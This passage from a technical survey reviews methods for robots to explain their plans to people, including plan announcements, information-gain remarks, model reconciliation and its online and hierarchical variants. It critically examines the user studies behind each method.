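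As printed, the search does not require the announced task to be the real one. It tries all six labels for $a_3$ and keeps whichever makes the plan easiest to understand. If "clean the bathroom" made the trip to the living room easier to label than "make coffee", the robot would announce the wrong task. An implementation should allow only the labels that correctly describe the robot's actions. With one correct label per action, this would also shrink the search to $2^3 - 1 = 7$ announcements for each timing.

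The score also tends to be higher for long announcements, although Gong and Zhang want the robot to say only what is necessary. Suppose the robot names $T_3$ but not $T_4$, and the person works out the purpose of $a_4$ unaided with probability 0.9. If the other two open actions then both get labels with probability 0.8, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Naming $T_4$ as well raises the score to 0.8, even if it gives the person no information about $a_2$.

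In a model with fixed links, for any shorter announcement, some longer one scores at least as well. In Gong and Zhang's model, the links depend on which tasks the robot names, so a shorter announcement can sometimes score higher, but the score does not penalize length. Subtracting 0.1 for each task named would reverse the result in this example.

### A robot maid on Mechanical Turk

Gong and Zhang tested the method in a simulated house with a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and two bedrooms. The robot has to make coffee and clean the bathroom. The person doesn't know which doors are locked or where the keys, coffee maker, coffee beans and vacuum cleaner are. To clean a locked bathroom, for example, the robot may have to fetch a key from one bedroom and the vacuum cleaner from the other.

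The labels in the training data came from rules representing an imagined observer. This observer expects the robot either to collect the coffee maker and beans and go to the kitchen, or to get the vacuum cleaner and go to the bathroom. An action that fits neither pattern gets no label until a later action reveals its purpose. Since the plans contained no useless actions, every inexplicable action eventually received the correct label. The training data therefore included no observer who stayed confused or drew the wrong conclusion, so the model may overestimate how much an announcement helps.

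For the test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the robot's actions one at a time and either marked each as "questionable" or let the robot continue. Gong and Zhang had inserted some random actions, which the workers knew they had to spot. Twenty workers saw the plans with announcements and 20 saw them without, and each judged 16 scenarios.

| | Average per plan |
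|---|---|
| Random actions inserted | 1.75 |
| Actions marked questionable, no announcements | 3.03 |
| Actions marked questionable, with announcements | 2.48 |

The averages don't show which actions people marked. If everyone spotted all the random actions, people wrongly questioned 1.28 valid actions per plan without announcements and 0.73 with them, a 43% reduction. But the group that heard announcements might instead have marked 1.25 random actions and 1.23 valid ones, which also adds up to its average of 2.48. In that case, the announcements would have made people less critical in general, including of actions that deserved criticism.

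The task may also have favoured the announcements. Someone looking for random actions can take any remark from the robot as a sign that the action was deliberate, whatever it says. Gong and Zhang don't report whether random actions also came with announcements. A third group that heard uninformative remarks would have shown how much the content mattered. The workshop paper reports a similar drop, from 1.60 questionable actions per plan to 0.99, and doesn't mention random actions. Neither paper reports a significance test.

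The study supports the idea that announcements help. It doesn't show that the search finds better announcements than a fixed rule would, because it didn't compare the method with simpler ones, such as announcing every action or naming the current task at regular intervals.

### Saying what the listener can't guess

A robot can also choose what to say based on how much it would inform the listener. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (conference paper 2022, preprint November 2025) applies this approach to a warehouse robot when a worker meets it in a corridor and asks what it is doing. Unlike the person waiting for coffee, the worker doesn't know the robot's goal.

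The robot estimates how probable the worker considers each combination of plan, goal and starting state. It then chooses the statement $o$ with the greatest information gain,

$$IG(o) = \log \frac{P(\pi_R, b_R \mid o)}{P(\pi_R, b_R)},$$

where $\pi_R$ is the robot's actual plan and $b_R$ is its actual goal and starting state. A statement has a high gain if it describes actions that belong to the robot's plan and to few of the others the worker has in mind.

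Suppose the robot will fetch one of four objects and leave by one of three doors, so the worker considers 12 equally likely plans, and that all of them pass through the central corridor. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the gain in bits:

| Statement | Plans that still fit | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "I will go to the central corridor." | 12 | 0 bits |
| "I will leave by the bottom door." | 4 | 1.58 bits |
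| "I will pick up the red circle." | 3 | 2 bits |
| Both the door and the object | 1 | 3.58 bits |

A robot that describes its plan from the beginning starts with the corridor, which tells the worker nothing. The program tries every combination of $N$ actions to find the best ones to mention. For a plan of nine actions and two remarks, there are 36 combinations.

In a study with ten participants, Persiani and Hellström compared this informative strategy with describing the plan in normal order and in reverse order. The robot revealed one more action at each step, and participants chose its goal from three options or said they didn't know. With the informative strategy, participants chose the right goal 85% of the time after hearing 20% of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching the same accuracy took half the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in normal order. Participants identified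 the goal significantly earlier with the informative strategy than with the normal order ($p = 0.0014$) or the reverse order ($p = 0.04$).

The informative strategy usually began with the objects and the exit, which make up most of the goal. A robot that stated only its goal might have done just as well, but the study didn't include one. Participants also didn't judge whether the plan made sense to them, which is what Gong and Zhang measured.

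If the listener already knows the goal, a detail of the plan can have a higher value under the information measure than the goal itself. Suppose that in the maid domain the coffee maker is equally likely, as far as the person knows, to be in any of four rooms. "I will make coffee" fits every plan and has no information value, while "I will pick up the coffee maker in the living room" fits only a quarter of the plans and is worth 2 bits. However, Gong and Zhang's robot announces that a particular trip is part of making coffee, and the measure can't assign a value to this because it covers only statements about which actions are in the plan.

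The information measure rules out false announcements. Announcing an action that isn't in the robot's plan makes the probability of the real plan zero, so the announcement's information gain is minus infinity.

### What people want a robot to mention

Both methods assume that the robot should speak, but a gesture might be enough. Han, Yanco and Phillips tested this with 366 people in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (2021). Participants watched a video of someone asking a robot for a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of the robot's reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. Each behaviour was shown with and without a headshake, making six versions.

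Participants wanted an explanation in all six cases. They wanted a short, humanlike summary on the spot, with only a few follow-up questions allowed. The main conclusions held in a repeat of the study with another 366 people 15 months later.

The gestures sometimes caused new confusion. Han and Yanco (2020) report in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* that participants took the headshake as disobedience and found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. The arm movement was supposed to be the legible gesture. It may well have shown which object the robot was trying to pick up, but not why the robot couldn't do so.

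Han and Yanco also analysed why people wanted an explanation. (They count 372 participants in the same experiment.) The most common reason, given by 98 people, was that the robot hadn't met their expectations. Another 43 wanted to fix the robot or get help for it, and 21 wanted to correct their own request. Those people could do something about the problem if the robot said "My arm can't reach the cup", but not if it said "I am moving my arm in order to hand you the cup", a sentence in the style of Gong and Zhang's template.

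A survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* compares different kinds of explanation more directly. Thirty-three people read about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as going to the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. They rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
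|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

These ratings suggest that Gong and Zhang's templates leave out the most useful part. In the maid domain, the template would produce something like "I will go to the living room in order to make coffee", without mentioning the coffee maker. Their fallback sentence names only the action, and people in the survey rated that kind of sentence lowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because someone who has just given the robot a single task already knows the goal. Their robot had two tasks, so naming one at least told people which task the trip was for. Still, the workshop paper's sentence about fetching the coffee maker gives the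 missing circumstance and is probably better than anything the templates can produce.

### When to speak

The kitchen survey supports Gong and Zhang's decision to speak only about puzzling actions. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3. If the team entered the ratings as 1 to 5, the fitted equation gives a 42% probability of wanting one for someone who wasn't surprised at all and 89% for someone in the middle of the scale. So people often wanted an explanation even for unsurprising actions.

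*Effective Explanations* proposes detecting surprise with a much simpler model than a conditional random field. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects to follow it. For example, the user expects the robot to go through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and then adds it to the set.

The robot therefore doesn't explain the same step twice to the same user, whereas Gong and Zhang's trained model would predict the same confusion every time. But the set doesn't record why the action made sense. Once a user has heard that the robot went to the dishwasher to open its door, they get no explanation the next time, even if the robot goes there for a different reason.

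The evidence is less clear on whether the robot should speak before or after the surprise. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, repeated part of the cup experiment in person with 24 people, using a different robot that failed to pick up blocks. Asked about the best time for an explanation, 79% chose "whenever something unexpected happens" and 17% chose the end. Only one person wanted it beforehand, which is when Gong and Zhang's robot speaks. 79% also wanted the robot to get their attention first, and Han (2021) reports the same preference in *Robot Explanations*.

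People may judge early explanations differently once they have experienced one. *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024) compared a robot that explained failures after they occurred with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. Participants rated the advance explanations as more timely and easier to understand, and they trusted the second robot more.

All three experiments on timing and gestures involved failures, which a robot often can't foresee. But a trip to the living room for the coffee maker is part of the plan, so the robot can know before it leaves that the trip will look odd. It can then explain the trip as it sets off, before the person has had time to wonder about it and close to the moment most of Ngo and colleagues' participants preferred.

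## Explanations that correct the human's model of the agent

Model reconciliation is a method for finding the facts that would explain a puzzling plan, such as the coffee robot's trip to the living room. A program compares the robot's model, $M_R$, with the person's model of the robot, $M_R^H$, and looks for the differences the person must know about to see the robot's plan as the best one.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), in response to planners that justified their plans using only their own models. The paper calls such an explanation a "soliloquy". It may suit an engineer who knows the system well, but it can be correct and still make no sense to a listener with a different model.

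### What counts as an explanation

To compare the models, the program breaks each one into small statements. Each statement describes one fact about the starting state or goal, or one precondition, effect or cost of an action. An explanation is a set of changes to $M_R^H$. Each change adds a statement that holds in $M_R$ or removes one that doesn't, so the robot can't give a false explanation.

Let $\widehat{M}$ be the person's model after the changes. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there, and $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $M$. A set of changes explains the robot's optimal plan $\pi^*$ if it narrows the gap between that plan and the best one the person can think of:

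$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) - C^*_{\widehat{M}} < C(\pi^*, M_R^H) - C^*_{M_R^H}.$$

The explanation is complete if the gap closes, so that $C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues count only complete explanations as explanations. An explanation is monotonic if it is complete and stays complete whatever further true corrections the person learns. It is concise if it contains few changes. These requirements pull against each other, and Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation that balance them differently:

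| Type | What the robot tells the person | Always complete? | Always monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | every difference between the models | yes | yes |
| Plan patch | every difference about actions in the plan | no | no |
| Minimally complete | the fewest changes that give a complete explanation | yes | no |
| Minimally monotonic | the fewest changes that give a monotonic explanation | yes | yes |

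A plan patch can omit the reason for a plan. If a rescue robot takes a detour because a corridor has collapsed, its plan contains no action in that corridor, so the patch leaves out the collapse, which is the one fact the commander needs.

### A robot that has to tuck in its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another location, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. It doesn't need a separate step to lower its torso, because tucking in its arm does that too.

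The person knows none of this, so the models differ in three ways:

- A: driving requires a tucked arm.
- B: driving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The person does know that the robot has a separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso. If every action costs 1, the eight possible sets of corrections have these effects:

| Corrections | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Cost | How the robot's plan looks |
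|---|---|---|---|
| none | pick up, drive, put down | 3 | one step too long |
| A | pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | optimal |
| B | pick up, crouch, drive, put down | 4 | impossible |
| C | pick up, drive, put down | 3 | one step too long |
| A, B | pick up, tuck, crouch, drive, put down | 5 | impossible |
| A, C | pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | optimal |
| B, C | pick up, tuck or crouch, drive, put down | 4 | optimal |
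| A, B, C | pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | optimal |

Correction A is enough by itself, so it is the minimally complete explanation. A plan patch would list all three corrections, since they all concern actions in the plan.

True statements can also make a plan seem worse. Before any correction, the person thinks the robot is wasting a step. If the robot mentions only B, the person thinks the plan can't work, because in their model the robot is still upright when it tries to drive. For the same reason, a person who accepts A and later learns B will find the plan impossible, so A is not monotonic.

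Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as the minimally monotonic explanation. According to the table, A and C would do equally well, which illustrates their proof that there can be several such explanations. The two pairs differ in what they leave unexplained. Completeness only rules out plans with a lower cost, so after hearing B and C, the person may still wonder why the robot tucked in its arm when crouching would have cost the same.

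*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others even when the corrections are equivalent in theory, so a designer can't choose between explanations by size alone. The original algorithm weights every correction equally, but a designer can give each one its own weight without changing the search.

### Searching through models

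An ordinary planner searches through states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through models instead:

1. Put the unmodified $M_R^H$ on a list.
2. Take from the list the model that needed the fewest corrections, and run an optimal planner on it.
3. If the robot's plan is as cheap as the planner's, return the corrections that led to this model.
4. Otherwise, add to the list every model that one more correction can produce, and return to step 2.

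When several models need equally few corrections, the program first tries corrections that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from $M_R$ and withholding corrections until the robot's plan is no longer optimal. In the Fetch example, the plan is no longer optimal if C is withheld, so the program never tries a larger set that includes C. It can withhold A or B but not both, so the robot must give two corrections.

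The searches are expensive because ten differences produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models, and each may require an optimal planner. In one Blocksworld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with three simpler checks:

- The robot's plan works in the corrected model.
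- The plan has become cheaper there, or the plan the person expected has stopped working.
- Every action contributes something that a later action or the goal needs.

On two Logistics problems this version stopped after three corrections, although a complete explanation needed five.

How much shorter a minimally complete explanation is than a full list of model differences depends on the domain. When the human's model differed from the robot's in ten ways, Chakraborti and colleagues found minimally complete explanations of two or three corrections in Blocksworld and one or two in Rover. In Logistics, which had only five differences, the robot had to mention four or all five. The team created each human model by deleting preconditions and effects from $M_R$ at random, so the simulated humans lacked knowledge but never believed in a precondition that didn't exist.

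### How people explain plans to each other

The definition of completeness assumes that the person plans as well as the robot, and the preference for small explanations assumes that people want no more than they need. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), which has the same main title as the founding paper, tested the approach in two experiments. Both used the damaged building in which the robot and its commander have different maps.

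In one experiment, participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map with the planned route beside the commander's outdated map, and had to mark corrections on the outdated map that would convince the commander that the route was valid and optimal. The 12 people who received only these instructions mostly marked every difference. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently pick out the relevant facts, but they didn't do so unprompted when the maps were small and time was unlimited.

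*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with such maps as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural way to explain plans. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because participants were instructed to explain the routes by correcting a map. More of them agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments, some of which compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives. Some participants left out corrections that the commander could infer from watching. For example, a commander who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor doesn't need to be told that it is open.

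In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their outdated map and had to judge whether it was optimal or merely valid. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The explanation appeared as corrections to the map, and the program chose at random among a model patch, a plan patch and a minimally complete explanation.

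The great majority of participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They could have done well by answering "optimal" whenever the robot explained itself, so the most informative cases are the maps where a plan patch showed only that the route was valid. Participants usually judged those routes correctly too. However, the analysis covers only people who chose to ask, and no comparison group judged the same routes without access to explanations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

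About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route by hand. People can't always tell that a plan is optimal in their own model, even on a small map, so a complete explanation may leave them unconvinced. (The exact rates are doubtful. The paper bases one of them on 382 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324 judgements.)

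Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But the models differed only in the location of rubble, which is easy to see on a corrected map. Explanations of the Fetch robot's hidden preconditions would probably be harder to understand.

### Giving each correction when the plan needs it

Even a minimal explanation can be too long to absorb at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split the explanation into parts and give each part during the plan's execution. In their example, a voice assistant knows that its owner is out of coffee beans and has a broken car. It mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee and suggests a taxi when he has to leave.

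The method has three variants, each with a different condition for staying silent:

| Variant | The robot can stay silent as long as |
|---|---|
| Plan prefix | the person's expected plan matches the robot's from the start up to the next action |
| Next action | the person's expected plan matches the robot's next action |
| Any prefix | at least one of the person's optimal plans begins the way the robot's does |

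The Fetch robot can pick up the block without comment, because the person expects that. Tucking in its arm is the first action the person doesn't expect, so the robot gives correction A just before doing it. If it later mentions B for some other reason, the person will wonder how it managed to drive. The plan-prefix variant rules out such a remark because it would make an earlier action look wrong. The next-action variant allows it, assuming that a busy person won't reconsider earlier actions.

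The any-prefix variant matters when several plans are equally good. Suppose the person knows B and C, so tucking and crouching cost the same. A planner that must predict a single plan may pick crouching, and the other two variants would then explain why the robot tucks in its arm instead. To avoid this, the any-prefix variant compares the person's lowest-cost plan with the lowest-cost plan that begins with the robot's actions. Both cost 4 here, so the robot gives no explanation.

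For the plan-prefix variant, the exact search works backwards from $M_R$ so that no later correction can undo an earlier match. This is so slow that the team uses a forward search instead, which backtracks when a later correction causes a conflict. The robot can still speak during the plan, but it has to work out all its remarks before the plan starts.

In simulations on ten problems, the average part contained between 1.0 and 1.7 corrections. The total per problem averaged 5.0 corrections for the plan-prefix variant, 6.3 for next action and 3.1 for any prefix, compared with 4.8 for minimally complete explanations given all at once. The any-prefix total shouldn't be lower than this 4.8 baseline. Once that variant has finished, the robot's whole plan is optimal in the person's model, so its corrections add up to a complete explanation, and a minimally complete explanation can't be larger than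 that. The program that computed the baseline probably required a planner to return the robot's exact plan, which is stricter than the definition and makes the explanations longer than necessary.

The human study used a simulated Mars rover. The team recruited 150 people online and kept 94 responses. Participants supervised the rover and marked each of its 30 actions as questionable or not. Two of the actions were random. Participants also solved spatial puzzles to keep them busy. Nobody had told them that the rover's storage was limited or that its camera needed calibrating. Besides the three variants, the team tested a minimally complete explanation given at the start and the same explanation split at random and spread evenly over the plan.

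| | Split at random | All at the start | Plan prefix | Next action | Any prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Actions judged correctly | 74.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Actions questioned | 8.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The three online variants did significantly better than both baselines on both measures ($p < 0.001$) and did not differ significantly from one another. They also led to lower workload ($p = 0.0068$) on the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

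Gong and Zhang's study of announcements left open whether people had become less critical in general. Here the two rows of results give an answer, if the first one counts all 30 actions. People who heard everything at the start must have wrongly questioned about 5.6 valid actions on average, and those in the online groups between 3.4 and 3.9. The online groups spotted about 1.5 of the two random actions, slightly fewer than the 1.7 with the explanation at the start. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. (The team writes that it excluded people who failed to identify the random actions. These figures fit only if spotting one of the two was enough.)

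The benefit seems to have come from hearing a correction shortly before the action it explained. Splitting the explanation was not enough, since the randomly split version did worse than the one given all at the start. Hearing less does not explain the benefit either, because the plan-prefix group received six corrections and the group that heard everything at the start received five.

### Choosing the order

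Sometimes the robot has to give all its corrections before anyone acts, but it can still choose their order, which affects how often the person revises the expected plan. Suppose the Fetch robot is going to give corrections A, B and C. If it gives them in the order A, C, B, the person revises the plan only once, to add "tuck", whereas the order B, A, C leads to three revisions: adding "crouch", adding "tuck", and then dropping "crouch".

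Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, call an explanation in an easily understood order progressive. They treat it as a decision process in which each state is a possible human model and each action is one correction. The effort of moving from model $M$ to model $M'$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$\rho(M, M') = \sum_i \theta_i\, \psi_i(M, M').$$

Some features measure how much the expected plan changes, for example by counting the actions a person would have to insert, delete or replace. Others depend on the domain. The program learns the weights $\theta_i$ by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their choices. It adjusts the weights to make the orders people chose as probable as possible relative to all other orders.

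To collect these choices, the team asked online workers to guide a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake. Participants explained changes, such as a fire or a power cut, one at a time. The program learned from 66 responses on five scenarios and then matched 23 of 27 responses (85%) on three new scenarios. The paper describes this as learning how people prefer to receive explanations, but the participants were giving them. It also doesn't compare the 85% with the result of a simple rule, such as always mentioning a fire first.

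Another test covered both roles. Participants had to leave a damaged nuclear plant while avoiding dangerous locations. The program told them which locations were dangerous, either in the learned order, in a random order, or by distance from the starting point.

| | Learned order | Random order | By distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who found the right plan | 26 of 27 | 41 of 48 | 8 of 12 |
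| Mental demand (TLX) | 56.2 | 63.1 | 57.4 |
| Weighted workload (TLX) | 41.9 | 52.5 | 58.4 |

The difference in weighted workload was statistically significant. The difference in correct plans is less certain, because one error in 27 and seven in 48 could easily reflect chance (one-sided Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.14$). The team also used only 87 of the 163 responses and excluded anyone who needed more than four minutes, which would remove people who struggled with an explanation. Because the groups were very unequal in size, it is hard to rule out that these exclusions affected one order more than another.

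The intended sign of the learned weights is also unclear. *Order Matters* describes $\rho$ as an effort to be minimised, but the learning formula makes orders with a high $\rho$ more probable, and the program looks for the order that maximises it. Taken literally, the printed weights for plan changes, 0.44 and 0.46, would favour orders that change the plan as much as possible, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. Normalising the weights may have removed their signs, so anyone who implements the method should check them.

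### Choosing the level of detail

A power cut in the office building puts the lift out of service and activates a PIN pad that locks one door. A robot could list these facts separately or say only that the power is out. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) let the robot choose how much detail to give. The robot groups related corrections under a common cause or purpose, which they call an intent. It states the intent first and adds details only until the person can see why it isn't doing what they expected.

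The robot uses reinforcement learning, with examples from people, to learn which intents to explain, while an ordinary planner works out the details. In the earthquake scenario, 13 detailed changes fall under five intents, so the upper-level search covers only $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

The team recruited 68 online workers and kept 54 responses on ten scenarios. Participants now played the trapped person. After each explanation, they predicted the next action and wrote down what the robot intended. They also had to spot three random actions among 36. The baselines were online explanation and progressive explanation.

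| | Hierarchical | Online | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions questioned | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Average size of explanation | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Hierarchical explanations also scored lowest for mental demand and time pressure on the TLX, and the paper reports significant differences in workload between the methods. The explanation sizes aren't directly comparable, because "the power is out" counts as one item even when it replaces several. The gain also depends on listeners working out the consequences. Most people know that a lift needs electricity, but few would guess that a power cut locks a door with a PIN pad.

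The accuracy figures also call for some caution. The paper reports the 94.4% as 51 matches out of 54 responses, which were all the responses the study kept. It does not state how many responses the other two methods received, or whether the same people judged all three.

### Inferring what a teammate has in mind

All these methods work out beforehand what the person doesn't know. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot infer it from a teammate's actions. For example, a robot and a person are making salad, and the robot has scheduled the person to fetch a plate, but the person takes another lettuce.

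The robot goes through the following loop:

1. Work out the fastest way to divide the remaining subtasks between the two.
2. Compare the person's movements with the paths they would take for each possible subtask, and update the probability that they are pursuing it.
3. If the probability of the scheduled subtask falls below a threshold, explain both partners' current goals and actions, with pictures of what each action changes.
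4. If the person carries on regardless, make a new schedule around what they are doing.

Whenever the robot explains a subtask, it also raises its estimate of how likely the person is to do that subtask, since someone who has been told about a plate, for example, is more likely to go and get it.

These explanations are closer to coaching than to model reconciliation. The robot treats its own plan as correct and tells the person what to do. It doesn't try to work out whether someone who takes a lettuce is unaware of the plate, has made a mistake or prefers a different plan. The researchers consider these causes too hard to tell apart.

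The experiment used a cooking game in which a person and a robot made two orders of apple juice. The analysis covered 27 of the 29 students recruited. Ten worked with a robot that inferred their intentions, ten with a robot that explained whenever they had been idle for 9.3 seconds, and seven with a robot that explained nothing. The two students left out were also in the group without explanations and never finished the task, so excluding them probably made that group look better.

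Gao and colleagues report that inferring intentions improved performance on the first order, but their overall test found no significant difference among the groups ($p = 0.152$). They rely on a comparison between two of the groups ($p = 0.044$), which can't come from the same analysis. When the overall result is $F(2, 24) = 2.038$, any two-sided comparison between two groups must have a $p$ of at least about 0.055, even without a correction for multiple tests. On the second order, the groups did not differ significantly ($p = 0.658$).

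The evidence about people's opinions is better. The groups differed significantly in how helpful ($p = 0.019$) and efficient ($p = 0.029$) they found the robot, and the robot that inferred intentions received the highest ratings. It was rated above the robot that waited for people to get stuck, which suggests that noticing a mistake early is worthwhile, at least for the person being helped.

### When the robot does not know the human's model

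The main objection to model reconciliation is that it only works if the program has both models to compare. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that somebody had already written $M_R^H$ in PDDL. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) warns that this assumption can lead to poor explanations. In the Fetch example, a person who already knew B would still find the plan impossible after correction A.

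A robot that is unsure what a person believes can look for an explanation that works for several possible human models at once. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls these conformant explanations, and they can also be used for a group of people with different beliefs. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the person already knows B. Correction A works only if they don't, but A and C together work either way, so the robot gives both. A monotonic explanation also works regardless of which true facts the person already knows, but it may fail if they hold false beliefs the robot never considered.

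*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) replaces the list of possible models with degrees of belief. A statement can then count as an explanation if it makes the conclusion more probable in the human model, even if not certain. If there were a 70% chance that the person didn't know B, correction A alone would work 70% of the time, and the designer could decide whether to add another sentence to be certain.

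The robot can also learn about the person's model from what they say. If someone asks why the Fetch robot doesn't just drive off, they probably don't know about the arm. *Approximating Human Models* describes earlier work that estimates the person's model from this kind of proposed alternative. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, do without an explicit model and instead train a labelling model to help decide which information would resolve the person's confusion. As with the labels used by Zhang and colleagues, this requires collecting enough examples instead of writing down $M_R^H$.

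Instead of estimating the person's model, the agent can hold a conversation with them. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes an explanation, the person evaluates it, and the robot uses the evaluation to make a new proposal. This requires both sides to be truthful, to understand each other perfectly and to describe the task in the same terms. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) organise the exchange as an argument aimed at helping the person understand the decision, and they report promising results with human participants.

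*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids comparing models by letting the person add constraints to the planning problem. Someone who thinks tucking in the arm is pointless can ask for a plan without it, and the planner will find that none exists. This method requires no knowledge of $M_R^H$, but the person has to know what to ask, and the result shows them that the arm has to be tucked in without explaining why.

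More recent proposals use language models to find the differences between the two models. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the human nor the robot has a complete model. The robot's model is still in PDDL, and a language model runs a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. This removes another of the original method's assumptions, that the robot's model is right whenever the two differ.

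*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers it unrealistic to ask the user of an assistive robot to describe everything they believe, so a language model uses the user's question and the robot's data to predict the relevant differences between the user's beliefs and the robot's model. For instance, it can explain that the robot doesn't know about an object, which the user may never have suspected. The robot no longer needs a written $M_R^H$, but it depends on a guess about what the person is missing. The Fetch table shows that if the guess is wrong, even a true correction can leave the robot's plan looking impossible.

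Even if the program knew the person better, the test for completeness would still be limited, because it requires the program to establish that a plan is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that no general procedure can do this for systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a drone that uses up its battery as it flies. It also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. A person may be satisfied to learn that a plan works and that the alternative they had in mind doesn't.

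## Choosing between expected behaviour and explanation

Doing what people expect often takes a robot more effort than necessary, while explaining its best plan takes up someone's attention. A compromise can sometimes work better, such as a slightly longer route that needs less explaining. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot whose new software lets it make complex manoeuvres. To avoid alarming its user, the robot could explain a few of the new abilities and otherwise keep to its old behaviour for a while.

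A planner that chooses a plan before searching for an explanation will miss such compromises. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search for the plan and the explanation together.

### Weighing explanations against extra cost

The search looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ to the person's model. The plan must work in $M_R$, and it must be optimal in the person's model once the person has heard the corrections. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the robot chooses the one that minimises

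$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \big(C(\pi, M_R) - C^*_{M_R}\big).$$

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is a weight $\alpha$ times the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's optimal plan. A high $\alpha$ makes the robot explain more and conform less, so it works in the opposite direction from the $\alpha$ in Zhang and colleagues' objective.

Suppose the person expects a detour that costs the robot 4 more than its optimal plan, and that the optimal plan needs an explanation of two facts. The detour scores $4\alpha$ and the explanation scores 2, so explaining wins once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. Now add a third route that costs 1 extra and needs only one fact:

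| $\alpha$ | Expected detour, no explanation | Third route, one fact | Optimal plan, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **1** | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | **1.5** | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 | **2** |

The third route is best for any $\alpha$ between 1/3 and 1, but a robot limited to conforming fully or explaining its optimal plan could not choose it.

The designer has to choose $\alpha$, and the right value depends on the units. If costs are in minutes instead of seconds, $\alpha$ has to be 60 times as large to produce the same behaviour.

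### Searching for the plan and the explanation together

The algorithm, called MEGA, goes through possible human models in the same order as the search for a minimally complete explanation, with those that need the fewest corrections first. It treats each model as follows:

1. Find the model's optimal plans.
2. Of these plans, take the one that costs the robot least and compute the objective. Keep the plan and its corrections if they are the best so far.
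3. If one of the model's optimal plans is also optimal in $M_R$, stop and return the best pair found. Otherwise, go on to the next model.

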